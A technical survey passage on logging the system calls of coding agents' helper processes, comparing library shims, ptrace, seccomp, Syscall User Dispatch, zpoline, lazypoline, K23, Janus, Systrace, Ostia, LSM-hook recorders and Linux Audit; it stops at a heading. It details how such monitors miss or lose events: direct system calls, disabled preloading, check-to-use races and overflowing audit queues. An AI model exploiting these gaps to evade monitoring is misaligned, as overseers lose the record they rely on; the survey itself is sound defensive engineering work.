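AI developers have to count runs as well as machines, because their agents also work during training and testing, with no employee at the keyboard. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in August that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered all the runs in which models used tools. By then, it required monitoring for every evaluation and reinforcement learning run (in which a model learns from scores on its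 attempts) that involved tools and a model at least as capable as one called Sol. It extended the requirement to all use of tools by Astra, a model it thought might have critical cyberattack capabilities.

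## Wrappers inside the monitored process: from library shims to K23

One way to record the 200 helpers that agent hooks miss is to put the recorder inside them, in a command or library they use or in their machine code. This is a form of interposition, which means placing code between a program and the kernel so that system calls pass through that code.

### Replaced commands and library functions

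The simplest version is a command wrapper. An administrator puts a small script called `npm` in a folder that the shell searches before the one with the real `npm`. When the agent runs `npm test`, the script logs the command and then starts the real program. The log covers only wrapped commands, and only when a program looks them up by name. Helpers that the test runner starts directly from the project's own folder would leave no entries.

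A library shim works one level lower. Most programs make system calls by calling functions in the C library, such as `open`. On Linux, the environment variable LD_PRELOAD can specify an extra library to load before the others. If that library has its own versions of `open` and `connect`, the program calls those instead, and they can write a log entry before passing the request on. This adds very little overhead and needs no change to the program.

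However, the kernel does not require programs to use the library. A program can make a system call directly, and the replaced library function then never runs. For this reason, Jain and Sekar, in *User-Level Infrastructure for System Call Interposition* (2000), judged library wrappers "not suitable for security-related applications" such as intrusion detection. Their reasoning still holds. They considered wrappers a better choice for tasks like transparent encryption, where a stricter method has high overhead.

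A shim can also miss calls from programs that aren't trying to avoid it. *zpoline* (Yasukata, Tazaki and colleagues, 2023) points out that glibc, the usual C library on Linux, often makes system calls internally without using the functions that a shim can replace. Preloading doesn't work for statically linked programs, which carry their libraries inside them. So if a shim's log doesn't mention the settings file, that is weak evidence that the test run never opened it.

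### Four Linux mechanisms compared

Linux has three interfaces for intercepting the system calls themselves. The oldest, ptrace, was designed for debuggers. At each system call, the kernel pauses the program and wakes a separate tracer process, which can read the arguments and the program's memory before letting the call continue. ptrace intercepts every call, but switching between processes takes time. Jain and Sekar measured roughly 34 microseconds per call on a 350 MHz Pentium II. This overhead slowed file compression by less than 2% and a heavily loaded web server by about 35%.

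seccomp runs a small filter inside the kernel, which permits or rejects each call. This is fast, but the filter receives only the call's number and raw argument values. For *openat*, one of those values is the memory address where the name "settings.ini" is stored, and Jacobs, Gülmez and colleagues, in *System Call Interposition Without Compromise*, note that a filter cannot follow such an address to read the name. A seccomp filter can instead hand the call to code outside the kernel that can read it, at the price of extra switches. Nobody can remove a filter once it is installed, even when the process loads a new program. Jacobs and colleagues count this as inflexible, though it would suit a recorder that has to follow 200 helpers.

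Syscall User Dispatch, added to Linux in 2021, interrupts a program when it makes a system call and runs a handler inside the same process, with full access to the call's arguments. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Syscall User Dispatch*, a one-byte switch in the process's own memory turns the redirection on and off. A malicious program could change that byte, and the documentation warns that the mechanism "should not be seen as a security mechanism". Starting a process or loading a new program also turns the redirection off, so a recorder would have to turn it on again in every helper.

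Binary rewriting replaces the machine instructions that make system calls with jumps to the recorder. The program then reaches the recorder without going through the kernel, which makes this the fastest of the four with full access to arguments. However, the rewriting tool has to find every such instruction without help from the kernel.

| Mechanism | Coverage | Access to arguments | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
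| ptrace | All system calls | Full | High |
| seccomp filter in the kernel | All system calls | Raw values only | Low |
| seccomp with a handler outside the kernel | All system calls | Full | Moderate |
| Syscall User Dispatch | All system calls while switched on | Full | Moderate |
| Binary rewriting | Only instructions the tool finds | Full | Low |

The table mostly follows Jacobs and colleagues' ratings. "Moderate" is relative to ptrace. In their stress test, Syscall User Dispatch made a trivial system call take about 21 times as long.

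### zpoline and lazypoline

Rewriting is hard on the x86-64 processors in most servers because the system call instruction is only two bytes long. A jump to an arbitrary address takes at least five bytes, so it would overwrite the instructions that follow.

zpoline, the tool that Yasukata and colleagues built, gets around this with a two-byte instruction that jumps to whatever address is in a register called `rax`. Before any system call, a program has to put the call's number in that register. The number for *openat* is 257, so the rewritten instruction jumps to memory address 257. zpoline fills the addresses from 0 to the highest call number with instructions that do nothing, followed by a jump to the recorder. Whatever the number, the program slides through to the same place, and the recorder can read the number and arguments from the registers.

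zpoline scans a program once, before its main function starts, and cannot rewrite code that appears later. Jacobs and colleagues demonstrated the gap with a small C program that a compiler translated in memory and ran immediately. Their trace from zpoline lacked a system call that they had added to the program, because the instruction did not exist when zpoline scanned.

Their own tool, lazypoline, closes this gap by using Syscall User Dispatch to catch the first use of each system call instruction, then rewriting that instruction so that later uses take the fast route. In the same test, it recorded the added call. On two web servers, a version that saved only the most basic registers kept at least 94.7% of normal throughput.

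### Exhaustive interposition and five classes of flaw

Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and colleagues (2025) examined both tools in *Clair Obscur* and then built a third, K23. They define exhaustive interposition as the ability to reliably interpose all system calls, which is close to complete mediation applied to a single interface.

Two of their five classes of flaw leave entries out of a log. The first is bypass. Both tools normally enter a new process through LD_PRELOAD, so the recorder is missing from any process that starts without that variable. Even ordinary software can cause this by accident, as a utility that the researchers wrote to test interposition did when it disabled their own library. lazypoline also does not stop a program from switching off Syscall User Dispatch.

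The second class is overlooked calls. zpoline can fail to recognise a system call instruction, and neither tool records anything before its library has loaded. Even `ls`, which lists the files in a folder, makes more than 100 system calls before that point. Both tools also miss requests, such as reading the clock, that a program can complete through shared code called the vDSO without entering the kernel.

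The other three classes can damage or disrupt the program under observation. Data may contain the same two bytes as a system call instruction, and a tool that rewrites them corrupts the data. zpoline can do this without an attack, while lazypoline does it only if an attacker has taken over the program's control flow.

Another class comes from using address 0. A program that jumps there by mistake normally crashes, which exposes the bug, but under lazypoline it continues into the recorder. zpoline checks for such jumps with a table that uses extra memory in every process. The last class affects only lazypoline, which changes instructions while other threads may be running them.

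A recorder that disrupts programs could be worse for a coding agent than one that misses some events. If rewriting made a test fail, the agent might spend its next hour changing correct code.

### How K23 combines an offline and an online phase

K23 rewrites only instructions that made a system call during an earlier offline phase. In that phase, an operator runs the program in a controlled environment with typical, harmless inputs. Syscall User Dispatch catches every call, and a logger records the library or program file containing the instruction and its position in that file. These positions stay the same from run to run, even though Linux loads the files at different addresses. The operator then locks the list against changes.

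Programs tend to make the same calls from the same few places, so a short list covers most calls. Gómez Moreno and colleagues found seven distinct instructions for `pwd`, which prints the current folder, and 92 for the database Redis.

The online phase starts with ptrace, which intercepts system calls from the program's first instruction onward. The tracer adds K23's library to LD_PRELOAD if it is missing. It also disables the vDSO, so reading the clock becomes a normal system call. Once the library has loaded, the tracer hands over what it has recorded so far and detaches.

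The library then rewrites the listed instructions in a single pass. It leaves Syscall User Dispatch on to catch calls from any instruction missing from the list, and it stops the program if something tries to turn Syscall User Dispatch off. When a process is about to load a new program, K23 attaches the tracer again and repeats the online phase.

### Measured coverage and overhead

The researchers split their five classes into nine specific flaws and compared the three tools on them. zpoline was exposed to five, lazypoline to six and K23 to none. They based the comparison on the published designs and code, plus small test programs that trigger each flaw. The results are good evidence that K23 fixes the known problems, but the list of flaws came from studying two earlier tools and may be incomplete.

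To measure overhead, they first made a trivial system call 100 million times. It took 1.13 to 1.16 times as long as normal with zpoline, 1.38 times with lazypoline and 1.28 to 1.39 times with K23, depending on its safety checks. Syscall User Dispatch alone took 15.3 times as long. Much of K23's overhead comes from keeping that mechanism on as a fallback, which slightly slows every call, including those it doesn't intercept.

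On two web servers and two databases, K23 kept 97.9% to 98.6% of normal performance on average, compared with 56.7% for Syscall User Dispatch alone. In K23's worst result, a web server kept 95.8%. In these tests, K23 passed each call to the kernel without recording it. A real recorder would also have to format and store an entry for each call, which could easily take longer than the interception.

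Servers are also a favourable case because they start once and run for a long time. Gómez Moreno and colleagues say that the slow ptrace phase is a small part of a program's running time, except for very short programs. The 200 helpers are very short programs, and K23 would repeat that phase for each one.

A measurement in slides from FOSDEM 2025 gives a rough idea of the overhead. With a tracer that combined ptrace and seccomp, 1,000 runs of the short program `cat` took 4.3 seconds, or 4.3 milliseconds each, including the time `cat` itself needed. If K23 added that much to every helper, a 20-millisecond process would take about a fifth longer. 200 helpers would add 0.9 seconds in total, which is hardly noticeable in a 60-second test run.

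The offline phase also suits coding agents less well than servers. An agent may write and compile a program and run it seconds later, before anybody can prepare a list for it. K23 would still catch the new program's calls through Syscall User Dispatch, but more slowly. The researchers defer programs that lack good sample workloads to future work.

### Sharing memory with the monitored program

K23's library runs inside the program it observes and shares its address space, the range of memory a process can use. Without further protection, the program can read and change anything the recorder keeps there, including its on/off switch and unsent log entries, either deliberately or because of a bug. If the program crashes, the recorder stops too, and unsent entries may be lost.

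Gómez Moreno and colleagues assume that some other mechanism protects this memory, and treat attacks on it as out of scope. They list candidate mechanisms, many of which use hardware features. This assumption is common in this research and lets them study coverage separately, but it means that K23 by itself addresses only one of Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor. *Making 'syscall' a Privilege not a Right* (2024), from the same line of work, treats rewriting as inherently insecure and describes a system that adds kernel mechanisms such as seccomp to restrict system calls.

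The protection also depends on the recorder. Jacobs and colleagues point out that memory isolation usually needs system call interposition, because some calls can change or bypass the protection. Failing to intercept even one of them may undo the isolation. A gap in coverage can therefore expose the recorder's memory, which can then be altered to create more gaps.

*Secpoline* (Sturm, Schelfhout and colleagues) goes further and argues that a recorder loaded as a shared library cannot be strongly isolated at all. Even with separate copies of its libraries, the recorder shares the loader's internal records and the environment variables with the program. K23 loads its library this way, so if the argument is right, protecting only the memory that K23 allocates for itself would not be enough against a hostile program.

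Secpoline loads the recorder and the program as separate executables in one process, each with its own loader and libraries. A processor feature called memory protection keys divides the process's memory into areas and denies the program access to the recorder's. Ordinary instructions can change those permissions, so Secpoline has to intercept those instructions as well.

Secpoline slowed compression of the Linux source code by 1.9%, a database benchmark by 8.8% and a large download by 25.9%. The download made more than 200,000 system calls. Secpoline also blocks or restricts some calls that attackers could use to defeat it, including seccomp. This could break legitimate programs, for example when a test suite starts a browser that uses seccomp for its own sandbox.

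Secpoline lets developers put large existing programs inside the recorder, which is one of its main attractions. Sturm and colleagues ran the Falco detection engine there unmodified, without its kernel module. In another test, they embedded a database proxy with over two million lines of code. In their security model, they assume that all code inside the recorder is free of exploitable bugs. That is a strong assumption for a program of that size, and a recorder that large conflicts with Anderson's requirement that a monitor be small enough to analyse.

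### The test run in a K23 record

K23 intercepts calls but lets developers decide what to log. Suppose a developer logs the name, arguments, result and time of every call, and starts the agent's shell under K23. The record of the test run would include the creation, program start and exit of all 200 helpers. It would also contain the name of the settings file and the address of the network connection, both of which the agent hooks left out. If the kernel refused access to the file, the record would show the attempt and the error.

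It would also be far longer than the 600 entries for the helpers' starts and exits. If each helper makes 100 calls while loading, as `ls` does, loading alone produces 20,000 entries. Each clock reading would add another entry, because K23 turns clock readings into system calls.

The record would still be incomplete. A helper killed by the kernel makes no exit call, so its record stops without one. If the tests send a command to delete a table to a database that was already running, the record includes the message but not the database's changes to its files. The entries also have no session ID, so an investigator would have to match them with the hook log by time and command.

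The entry for the settings file is also vulnerable to a check-to-use race, because the recorder copies the file's name from memory that the program's other threads can change.

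## Interposition from outside the process: the lessons of Janus

Moving a recorder into a separate process protects its memory, because the kernel keeps the memory of different processes apart, but it does not remove the check-to-use race. The developers of Janus, a tool that controlled programs from a separate process, ran into this race and several related problems over years of rewrites. In *Traps and Pitfalls*, Garfinkel (2003) describes their mistakes and says that most matter just as much for tools that detect intrusions by watching system calls.

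Janus was a sandbox, a program that limits what another program can do. According to MIT's teaching notes, the original example was a web browser that opened documents in a viewer called Ghostscript. A malicious document could make the viewer read and write other files or start programs. A coding agent takes a similar risk when it runs a downloaded project's test suite.

### One request to open a file

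Janus consisted of a kernel module, with fewer than 2,000 lines of code, and an ordinary process called the monitor. The monitor read a policy that listed the files and network resources a program could use. If the test run had started under Janus, opening the settings file would have taken four steps:

1. The test runner makes a system call to open "settings.ini". A hook at the kernel's entry point passes control to the Janus module.
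2. The module puts the test runner to sleep and notifies the monitor.
3. The monitor gets the details of the call from the module, compares them with the policy and sends back a decision.
4. If the decision is to allow the call, the kernel carries it out as usual. Otherwise, the test runner receives an error.

A monitor that kept a log would write its entry at step 3, before the kernel opened the file. The entry would record only a request, like Elastic's entry for a shell command that has not yet run. The monitor would need the call's result to record whether the file opened.

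*Ostia* (Garfinkel, Pfaff and Rosenblum, 2004) describes the second version of Janus in more detail. When a program started another process, the module held the new process until the monitor attached to it, so a log would have covered all 200 helpers from their first instruction. If the monitor closed its connection to a process, the module killed that process. The tests could therefore never have continued unobserved, but a crash in the monitor would have ended them.

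Janus kept its overhead down by not intercepting reads and writes on files that were already open. It could skip these because a sandboxed program started with essentially no open files and had to request each one. A recorder built this way would log that the test runner opened the settings file for reading, but not how much of the file it read.

### Keeping a private copy of the kernel's state

A monitor often needs information that the system call does not contain, such as what a file descriptor refers to. It can get this information by recording the earlier calls that opened the file or connection.

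Janus recorded each network socket's protocol when the program created the socket, and looked up the record later. However, the programmers had overlooked a system call that can make an existing descriptor refer to a different socket, so the records could become wrong. They were experienced Unix programmers, and several other people read the code, but nobody noticed the mistake until a rewrite several years later.

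In a recorder, this kind of mistake produces entries that look normal but name the wrong file or connection. A single missed call can affect every later entry for that descriptor until the program closes it. This can happen without an attacker, since shells routinely reassign descriptors when they redirect a command's output to a file.

The fix is to query the kernel for the information Janus needs instead of inferring it. The kernel already had this information, but the developers had missed the interface for getting it. Querying the kernel adds some overhead to each decision, and avoiding that overhead was part of the appeal of having Janus keep its own record.

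The same problem arises when a monitor imitates the kernel's code. To compare "settings.ini" with a policy, Janus had to turn it into a full path. The full path depends on the process's working directory and on any symbolic links, which are file system entries that redirect to another file or directory. It can also depend on the process's root directory, which on Linux can differ between processes. Janus first resolved paths in the monitor and got some of these cases wrong.

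In the later version, the module called the kernel's own function for resolving names on behalf of the requesting process. This gave the same answer the kernel would reach at that moment. It also removed several hundred lines of code from the monitor.

### Overlooking indirect routes

A program can affect a file without making any of the calls that normally open or change files. When a program crashes, for example, the kernel may write the contents of the program's memory to a file called a core dump. A process can also pass an open file or network connection to another process through a local socket, or ask a background service to do the work.

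Each route makes a log incomplete or misleading in a different way. A recorder that hooks only the usual file calls does not record the core dump. If one process opens a network connection and passes it to a helper, the log attributes the connection to the process that opened it, even if only the helper uses it. If a background service reads the settings file for the test run, the log may record the read correctly but not link it to the agent.

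Garfinkel's solution is to identify every direct and indirect route, including those that need several processes to cooperate. Later sandboxes also controlled the calls that pass open files between processes, and a recorder can log those calls. Core dumps are easy to account for once a developer knows about them. Most of the work is finding the routes, because the Unix interface is large and some of its side effects are obscure.

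Services that access files for other programs are harder to deal with. Provos (2003), in *Improving Host Security with System Call Policies*, notes that system call interposition does not account for them. Whoever writes a sandbox policy has to consider this before letting a program contact such a service. A recorder could monitor the services as well, but a service may be working for many programs at once. An investigator would then need the service's own log to learn which request led to which file access.

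### Races over arguments, file names and shared state

In Janus, the monitor approved a call and the kernel carried it out a little later. Anything that affected the call's meaning and could change in between created a check-to-use race.

When a program makes a system call, it passes simple numbers to the kernel in registers, and the kernel copies them immediately. A file name stays in the program's memory, and the kernel normally copies it just before using it. Another thread or process that shares that memory can change the name after the monitor has read it but before the kernel copies it.

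The Janus module fixed this by copying the name into kernel memory once, as soon as it intercepted the call. Both the monitor and the kernel then used this copy, which no ordinary program could change. Garfinkel preferred this fix because it was simple to verify, even for programs with several threads.

Copying took up about a quarter of the module's code. It also created a risk that a bug in the module would give an untrusted program access to kernel memory, because the kernel, which normally accepts arguments only from the program's memory, now had to accept them from its own. The developers reduced this risk by listing each call's arguments in a table, so one piece of code could handle them all.

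Garfinkel also considered repairs that needed less kernel code. An earlier version of Janus copied arguments to a read-only area inside the monitored program, but the monitor then had to guard every call that could make the area writable again. Another option was to check that arguments were not in shared memory, which required no kernel changes but limited the programs Janus could support.

A file name can come to refer to a different file even if its text cannot change. Another process may redirect a symbolic link or move a directory on the path while the monitor is deciding. The log entry then has exactly the name the program requested, but the kernel opens another file.

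Resolving the name in the kernel ensures that the monitor and the kernel use the same rules, but the file system can still change afterwards. Garfinkel states that a resolved name alone does not solve this race, and finds a gap in each of three increasingly strict rules against symbolic links. Garfinkel suggests instead that a program follow a path one directory at a time or have a trusted process open files for it. Linux now has a version of the open call that can refuse symbolic links anywhere in a path, as MIT's notes mention.

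Threads in one process can share a working directory and a table of open files. If one thread changes the directory while another is waiting for a decision, "settings.ini" may then refer to a file in a different place. Copying the name does not prevent this, because the directory has changed, not the name.

Garfinkel had no working fix for this. One idea was to have the kernel module lock the shared state during a decision, but nobody knew how much that would slow programs down. Janus therefore did not support multi-threaded programs, and Garfinkel knew of no similar sandbox outside the kernel that had solved the problem. Relatively few Linux programs used threads in 2003. Today the restriction would rule out `npm test` in the running example, because npm runs on Node.js, which starts several threads even for a simple script.

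### Why observing can be harder than blocking

A passive recorder never has to decide whether to allow anything, but Garfinkel argues that its task is in some ways harder than a sandbox's. A sandbox can deny calls that would make other calls difficult to interpret, such as those that create threads, while a recorder has to make sense of whatever the program does.

Too many calls arriving at once are also not a problem for a sandbox, because each caller waits for the sandbox's decision. A passive recorder lets the program continue, so it may fall behind and lose events. People may also be less willing to accept a slower machine for detecting an intruder than for stopping one.

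A sandbox must decide before the kernel acts, but a recorder can write its entry afterward. Once the kernel has found and opened the settings file, a recorder inside the kernel can log the file itself instead of the name the program supplied.

In an ordinary test run, these races probably make few log entries wrong, because a link or working directory would have to change by coincidence during a very short pause. But malicious code could cause such a change on purpose. The log is therefore least reliable when someone suspects malicious code, which is usually why an investigator consults it.

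### Systrace: one name for the policy, the log and the kernel

Provos built Systrace, a sandbox for Linux, Mac OS X and two versions of BSD, with almost the same structure as Janus. Its kernel part handled simple decisions, such as always allowing reads from open files, and sent the rest to a separate process called the policy daemon. An administrator could also add the word "log" to a rule to make the operating system record every matching call and the decision on it. The administrator could list every program that a user ran by starting the user's shell under Systrace and logging all calls to *execve*.

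When a program asked to open a file, the daemon worked out the full path and resolved its symbolic links. It returned the resolved path to the kernel, which stored it in a buffer that the program could read but not change. The kernel then opened the file by that path and refused to follow any symbolic links, since a resolved path should not contain any. If another process had put a link into the path in the meantime, the call would fail.

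A company in Michigan that sold shell accounts used Systrace to sandbox more than 200 people. It logged all denied calls, program starts and outgoing connections, which produced about 350,000 entries for 142 users over two months, or roughly 40 per user per day. A log of every system call would contain far more.

Asking a separate process for each decision was slow. Provos measured the time per call on a 1.14 GHz Pentium III:

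| System call | Not monitored | Decision in the kernel | Decision by the daemon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the user's ID | 0.35 µs | 0.46 µs | 37.7 µs |
| Opening a file, path with one component | 5.5 µs | 5.9 µs | 139 µs |
| Opening a file, path with four components | 5.5 µs | 5.9 µs | 231 µs |

Most of the extra time for the simplest call came from switching to the daemon and back. Resolving a file name added about 30 microseconds for each component of the path. If each of the 200 helpers opened 20 files with four-part paths, the tests would take about 0.9 seconds longer on that machine.

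How much a program slowed down depended on how often it needed the daemon. Compressing a file took 0.2% longer, while unpacking and compiling a program took 31% longer. During the compilation test, the number of system calls rose from about 137,000 to 726,000 because the daemon made many of its own to resolve names. Compilation is more like a coding agent's work than compression is, since it starts many short programs that open many files.

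Provos concluded that evasion was no longer possible. Later researchers were more cautious about system call interposition in general. *Secure Namespaced Kernel Audit for Containers*, by Lim, Stelea and colleagues, cites Watson (2007) as evidence that such races can make audit records differ from what the kernel did.

### Opening the file on the program's behalf

Garfinkel and colleagues took a different approach in Ostia, their successor to Janus. The kernel blocked the sandboxed program from opening files or creating sockets directly. A small library in the program sent each request to a trusted process, which checked the policy, opened the file itself and passed the open file back.

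This closes the gap between the check and the use, because the same process does both. That process works from its own copy of the name, which the program cannot change, and it can follow the path without races over links. If it kept a log, each entry would describe its own actions. The library does not need protection from the program, since the kernel refuses any request that bypasses the library. Ostia needed only about 200 lines of kernel code.

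Linux now has a mechanism, seccomp user notification, that developers can use in either way. A seccomp filter hands a system call to a separate process, the supervisor. Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)* describes a sequence much like the one in Janus. The kernel pauses the program and sends the supervisor the call's number and arguments. The supervisor can read the file name from the program's memory, then either supply a result itself or tell the kernel to continue with the original call.

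If the supervisor tells the kernel to continue, the kernel reads the name from the program's memory again, and the name may have changed. *seccomp_unotify.2* therefore warns that the mechanism "must not be used to make security policy decisions". Brauner, Cook and Kerrisk added this warning after Jann Horn of Google reported the problem. According to the Linux kernel documentation, ordinary seccomp filters avoid this race because they never read file names from the program's memory.

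The warning is about enforcing a policy, but a log has the same weakness. If a supervisor records the name and lets the call continue, the kernel may use a different name from the one recorded. The Janus module avoided this for arguments by making the kernel use the copy that the monitor had checked. When a call continues, seccomp user notification has no equivalent step.

A signal, a short message that interrupts a process, can also make a supervisor's log inaccurate by cancelling the call while the supervisor is examining it. The log may then contain a request that the kernel never carried out. Sometimes the kernel restarts the call and notifies the supervisor again, so a single attempt to open the settings file could appear twice.

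The supervisor could also read the wrong process's memory if the program exits and Linux gives its process ID to a new one. To guard against this, the supervisor can use the notification's unique ID to ask the kernel whether the call is still waiting. The manual recommends checking after every read of the program's memory, before using the data.

Since Linux 5.9, a supervisor can open the file itself and place it directly in the program's table of open files, as Ostia's trusted process did in effect. This removes the race over arguments. However, the supervisor has to open the file as the kernel would have for that program, using the program's working directory and permissions. A mistake would be another case of imitating the kernel incorrectly, and could break the tests as well as the log.

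### Recording at LSM hooks

Garfinkel questioned whether the system call boundary was still the best place to intercept programs, and pointed to LSM hooks, which Linux was about to gain. Wright, Cowan and colleagues (2002) explain in *Linux Security Modules* that each hook receives the kernel's own data structure for an object, such as a file the kernel has found. A recorder at the hook therefore doesn't need to read the object's name from the program's memory or resolve it again.

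LSM hooks therefore include the fixes that Janus had to add. They also help with some indirect routes, because they guard objects rather than particular system calls. If a background service read a file for the test run, the log would still record the read, but under the service's name.

Wright and colleagues designed the hooks only for access control, not for auditing, partly because kernel developers more readily accepted the need for access control. The hooks therefore generally don't run when the kernel's ordinary permission checks have already refused a request.

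A hook that runs before an action also can't show that the action succeeded. In the 2002 design, the kernel called one hook before creating a directory and a second hook afterwards only if the directory had been created. A recorder could use both hooks to distinguish an attempt from a success. For actions without a second hook, it would have to get the result elsewhere, for example at the end of the system call.

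saBPF, which Lim and colleagues presented in 2021, uses LSM hooks to record individual containers. It runs eBPF programs when a process in a chosen container reaches a hook, and it adds almost no overhead for processes in other containers. This would suit a machine where a coding agent runs its commands in a container of its own. saBPF requires changes to the Linux kernel, however, so an administrator cannot simply install it on a standard system.

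ProvBPF is a recorder built on saBPF. At each hook, a small eBPF program creates a record and puts it in a buffer, and a separate process later saves it. The monitored program does not have to wait for that process, whereas programs monitored by Janus and Systrace had to wait for an outside process.

A single system call can trigger many hooks. Opening a file triggers at least one hook for the file and one for each directory in its path, so opening a file with ten directories in its path triggers at least eleven. Starting a program triggers at least four hooks, plus one for each directory in the program's path. If the 200 helpers load programs that are five directories deep, starting them triggers at least 1,800 hooks. The directory checks are useful in a log because they show how a program searches the file system, but they also add overhead for each directory in the path.

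With ProvBPF, opening and closing a file took 46% longer than on an unmodified system, and creating a process took 8% longer. Building the Linux kernel took 5% longer. A web server and two data stores handled 6% to 11% fewer requests. CamFlow, an older recorder that also uses LSM hooks, slowed the kernel build by 19%. Lim and colleagues attribute much of the difference to CamFlow's complex rules, which it evaluates while programs run. ProvBPF applies its rules earlier, when a developer compiles the recorder.

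ProvBPF deliberately omits some information. If a process reads the same file many times in a row, ProvBPF combines the reads into one record, so the log shows that data went from the file to the process but not how many reads occurred. It also ignores its own logging process, because saving each record would otherwise create another record, without end. Both choices are sensible, but anyone who relies on the log needs to know about them.

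To check the recorder, Lim and colleagues analysed the kernel's source code to predict which records each system call should produce. They then ran test programs and compared the actual records with the predictions. This can reveal missing or incorrect records for the tested calls, but not how the recorder performs when the buffer is full.

### Keeping the request and the result

Some current recorders, such as Aqua Security's open-source tool Tracee, collect events at both the system call interface and the LSM hooks. Aqua Security's *Secure Tracing and Race Conditions* acknowledges that a program may be able to change a system call's arguments after Tracee has read them. For critical monitoring, it recommends comparing each system call event with the matching LSM event. If the two name different programs, somebody may have changed the argument in between. Aqua Security also advises anyone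 who uses only system call events to document the risk.

Tracee's event for opening a file makes this comparison easier. According to Aqua Security's *security file open*, it includes both the name from the system call and the resolved path of the file. For the test run, one field would contain "settings.ini" and the other the full path of the file the kernel found.

Most differences between the two are harmless. A short name never matches a full path exactly, and many systems use symbolic links for common programs. On Debian, for example, `/bin/sh` is a link to the dash shell, so a request for `/bin/sh` normally runs dash. To judge whether a difference is suspicious, an investigator needs to know the process's working directory and where the links pointed at the time, and both may have changed since.

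Keeping both kinds of event also preserves attempts that the kernel refuses before it reaches an LSM hook, but it makes the log larger. The 200 helpers would produce at least 400 entries for program starts alone, instead of 200.

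## Kernel audit under load: the eAudit experiments

A recorder can keep both the request and the result only if it stores entries as fast as programs generate them. A kernel recorder has to pass its events to an ordinary program, which writes them to disk. If that program falls behind, the recorder must either slow down the programs it observes or lose events. In *eAudit*, Sekar, Kimm and Aich (2024) measured both effects in several recorders, then built a recorder designed to avoid them.

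### From a kernel probe to the disk

Linux Audit, the standard audit system for Linux, consists of code in the kernel and a background program called auditd. *Syscall Auditing at Scale*, an older article by engineers at the messaging company Slack, describes how events get from the kernel to auditd. If an administrator has added a rule to record every call to *execve*, the kernel creates a text record when one of the 200 helpers in the test run makes that call to load its program. The kernel queues the record and sends it through a netlink socket, a channel between the kernel and ordinary programs, to auditd, which adds it to a log file. One event can take up several lines, which may arrive out of order or mixed with lines from other events.

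A recorder based on eBPF works similarly. Its kernel program, called a probe, copies the call's arguments and result into a buffer, and an ordinary process writes them to a file.

### When events arrive faster than the recorder can store them

Suppose programs produce 300,000 events a second, the recorder can store 100,000 a second, and its buffer holds one million. The backlog grows by 200,000 events a second, so the buffer fills in five seconds. After that, the recorder loses two of every three new events.

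A burst shorter than five seconds would cause no loss, but over a full minute the recorder would lose 11 million of 18 million events, or 61%. Doubling the buffer would reduce the loss only to 10 million, because a larger buffer does not make storage faster.

A recorder could instead make programs wait until its buffer has room. It would then lose no events, but once the buffer was full, programs could produce only 100,000 events a second, so a minute's work would take almost three minutes.

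The test run can produce a burst like this even if its average rate is low. If all 200 helpers load within a tenth of a second and each makes 100 system calls, they produce 20,000 calls at a rate of 200,000 a second. The buffer in this example could easily hold them all, but one that holds only a few dozen events could not.

### Four recorders on a small machine

Sekar and colleagues first tested Linux Audit, CamFlow, ProvBPF and sysdig, a monitoring tool that records system calls through a kernel module. They used a computer with a two-core Intel i7-6500U processor and 8 GB of memory. They tried every setting that could affect performance and kept those that performed best, but required each tool to record enough to trace data between programs, files and network connections. For Linux Audit and sysdig, this meant logging 80 different system calls.

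To measure losses, the researchers needed to know how many events to expect, so they chose two simple benchmarks. Postmark imitates the file activity of a mail server, and shbm is a script that repeatedly starts the tiny program `echo`, much as the test runner starts its helpers. Both were single-threaded to avoid overloading the recorders.

CamFlow still lost about 66% of the events on Postmark, and ProvBPF lost about 98%. The researchers then added pauses to the benchmarks to see whether the recorders could keep up with a slower program. Sysdig captured everything once the benchmarks ran about three times slower. CamFlow needed them to run 8 to 16 times slower, and ProvBPF needed them to run around 100 times slower to capture even a significant share.

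Linux Audit lost nothing even when no pauses were added, but it slowed shbm by a factor of about five and Postmark by about eight. The table gives the Postmark results. Processor time is the recorder's own use as a percentage of the benchmark's, measured with enough pauses to keep losses below 10%.

| Recorder | Slowdown at which it captured all events | Recorder's processor time | Log from a three-minute run |
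|---|---|---|---|
| sysdig | About 3 times, from added pauses | 165% | 9 GB |
| CamFlow | About 16 times, from added pauses | 362% | 41 GB |
| Linux Audit | About 8 times, caused by the recorder | 654% | 26 GB |

These results also show that an overhead figure means little without a figure for event loss, because a recorder that drops events avoids the work of storing them. When Sekar and colleagues ran Postmark without pauses, CamFlow slowed it by roughly as much as CamFlow's developers had reported, but it dropped most of the events. The modest overheads that Lim and colleagues measured for ProvBPF may therefore not apply to a recorder that keeps every event.

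The comparison was not entirely even. CamFlow and ProvBPF needed particular versions of the Fedora operating system, so the researchers ran them in a virtual machine, while the other two ran directly on the hardware. The researchers also found that recent versions of Fedora compress files by default, which slows storage and increases losses. But virtualisation alone is unlikely to account for a loss of 98%.

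### What Linux Audit does when its queue is full

Grubb's manual page *audit_set_backlog_limit(3)* gives the default limit of Linux Audit's queue as 64 events and warns that bursts of activity can overrun it. If all 200 helpers started before auditd read anything from the queue, their program starts alone would exceed the limit.

When the queue is full, the kernel waits before trying to add more events, which gives auditd a chance to catch up (Grubb, 2014, *audit_set_backlog_wait_time*). The default wait is 60 seconds. This waiting probably explains much of why Linux Audit slowed the benchmarks in the eAudit study instead of losing events. A similar slowdown in the test run could make some tests exceed their time limits.

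An administrator can also choose what the kernel does if it still can't record an event. Grubb (2015), in *audit_set_failure(3)*, lists three settings:

- **0, silent:** The kernel skips the record, reports nothing and continues.
- **1, report:** The kernel writes the record to its own message log. This is the default.
- **2, panic:** The kernel stops the machine, so that nobody can use it after audit events have been lost.

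The silent setting is a poor choice for evidence because it gives no warning when records are lost. The panic setting is a drastic way to fail closed, since a coding agent that repeatedly ran a demanding test suite could crash a developer's machine. This may be acceptable where an unrecorded action would be worse than an outage, but few developers would tolerate it on a laptop.

Problems other than a full queue also trigger the chosen response. In a 2013 reply to a user, Grubb (*What constitutes -f failure?*) also listed errors in sending events to auditd, a shortage of kernel memory and events arriving above a set rate limit. Grubb added that the setting applies only to the kernel and auditd has its own settings for errors.

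ManKier's *auditd.conf* lists what auditd can do when disk space runs low, including ignoring the problem, sending a warning, deleting the oldest logs and halting the machine. An administrator could therefore set the kernel to panic at the first lost event while auditd routinely deletes old logs, so a claim that no events are missing depends on both settings.

### eAudit's two levels of buffers

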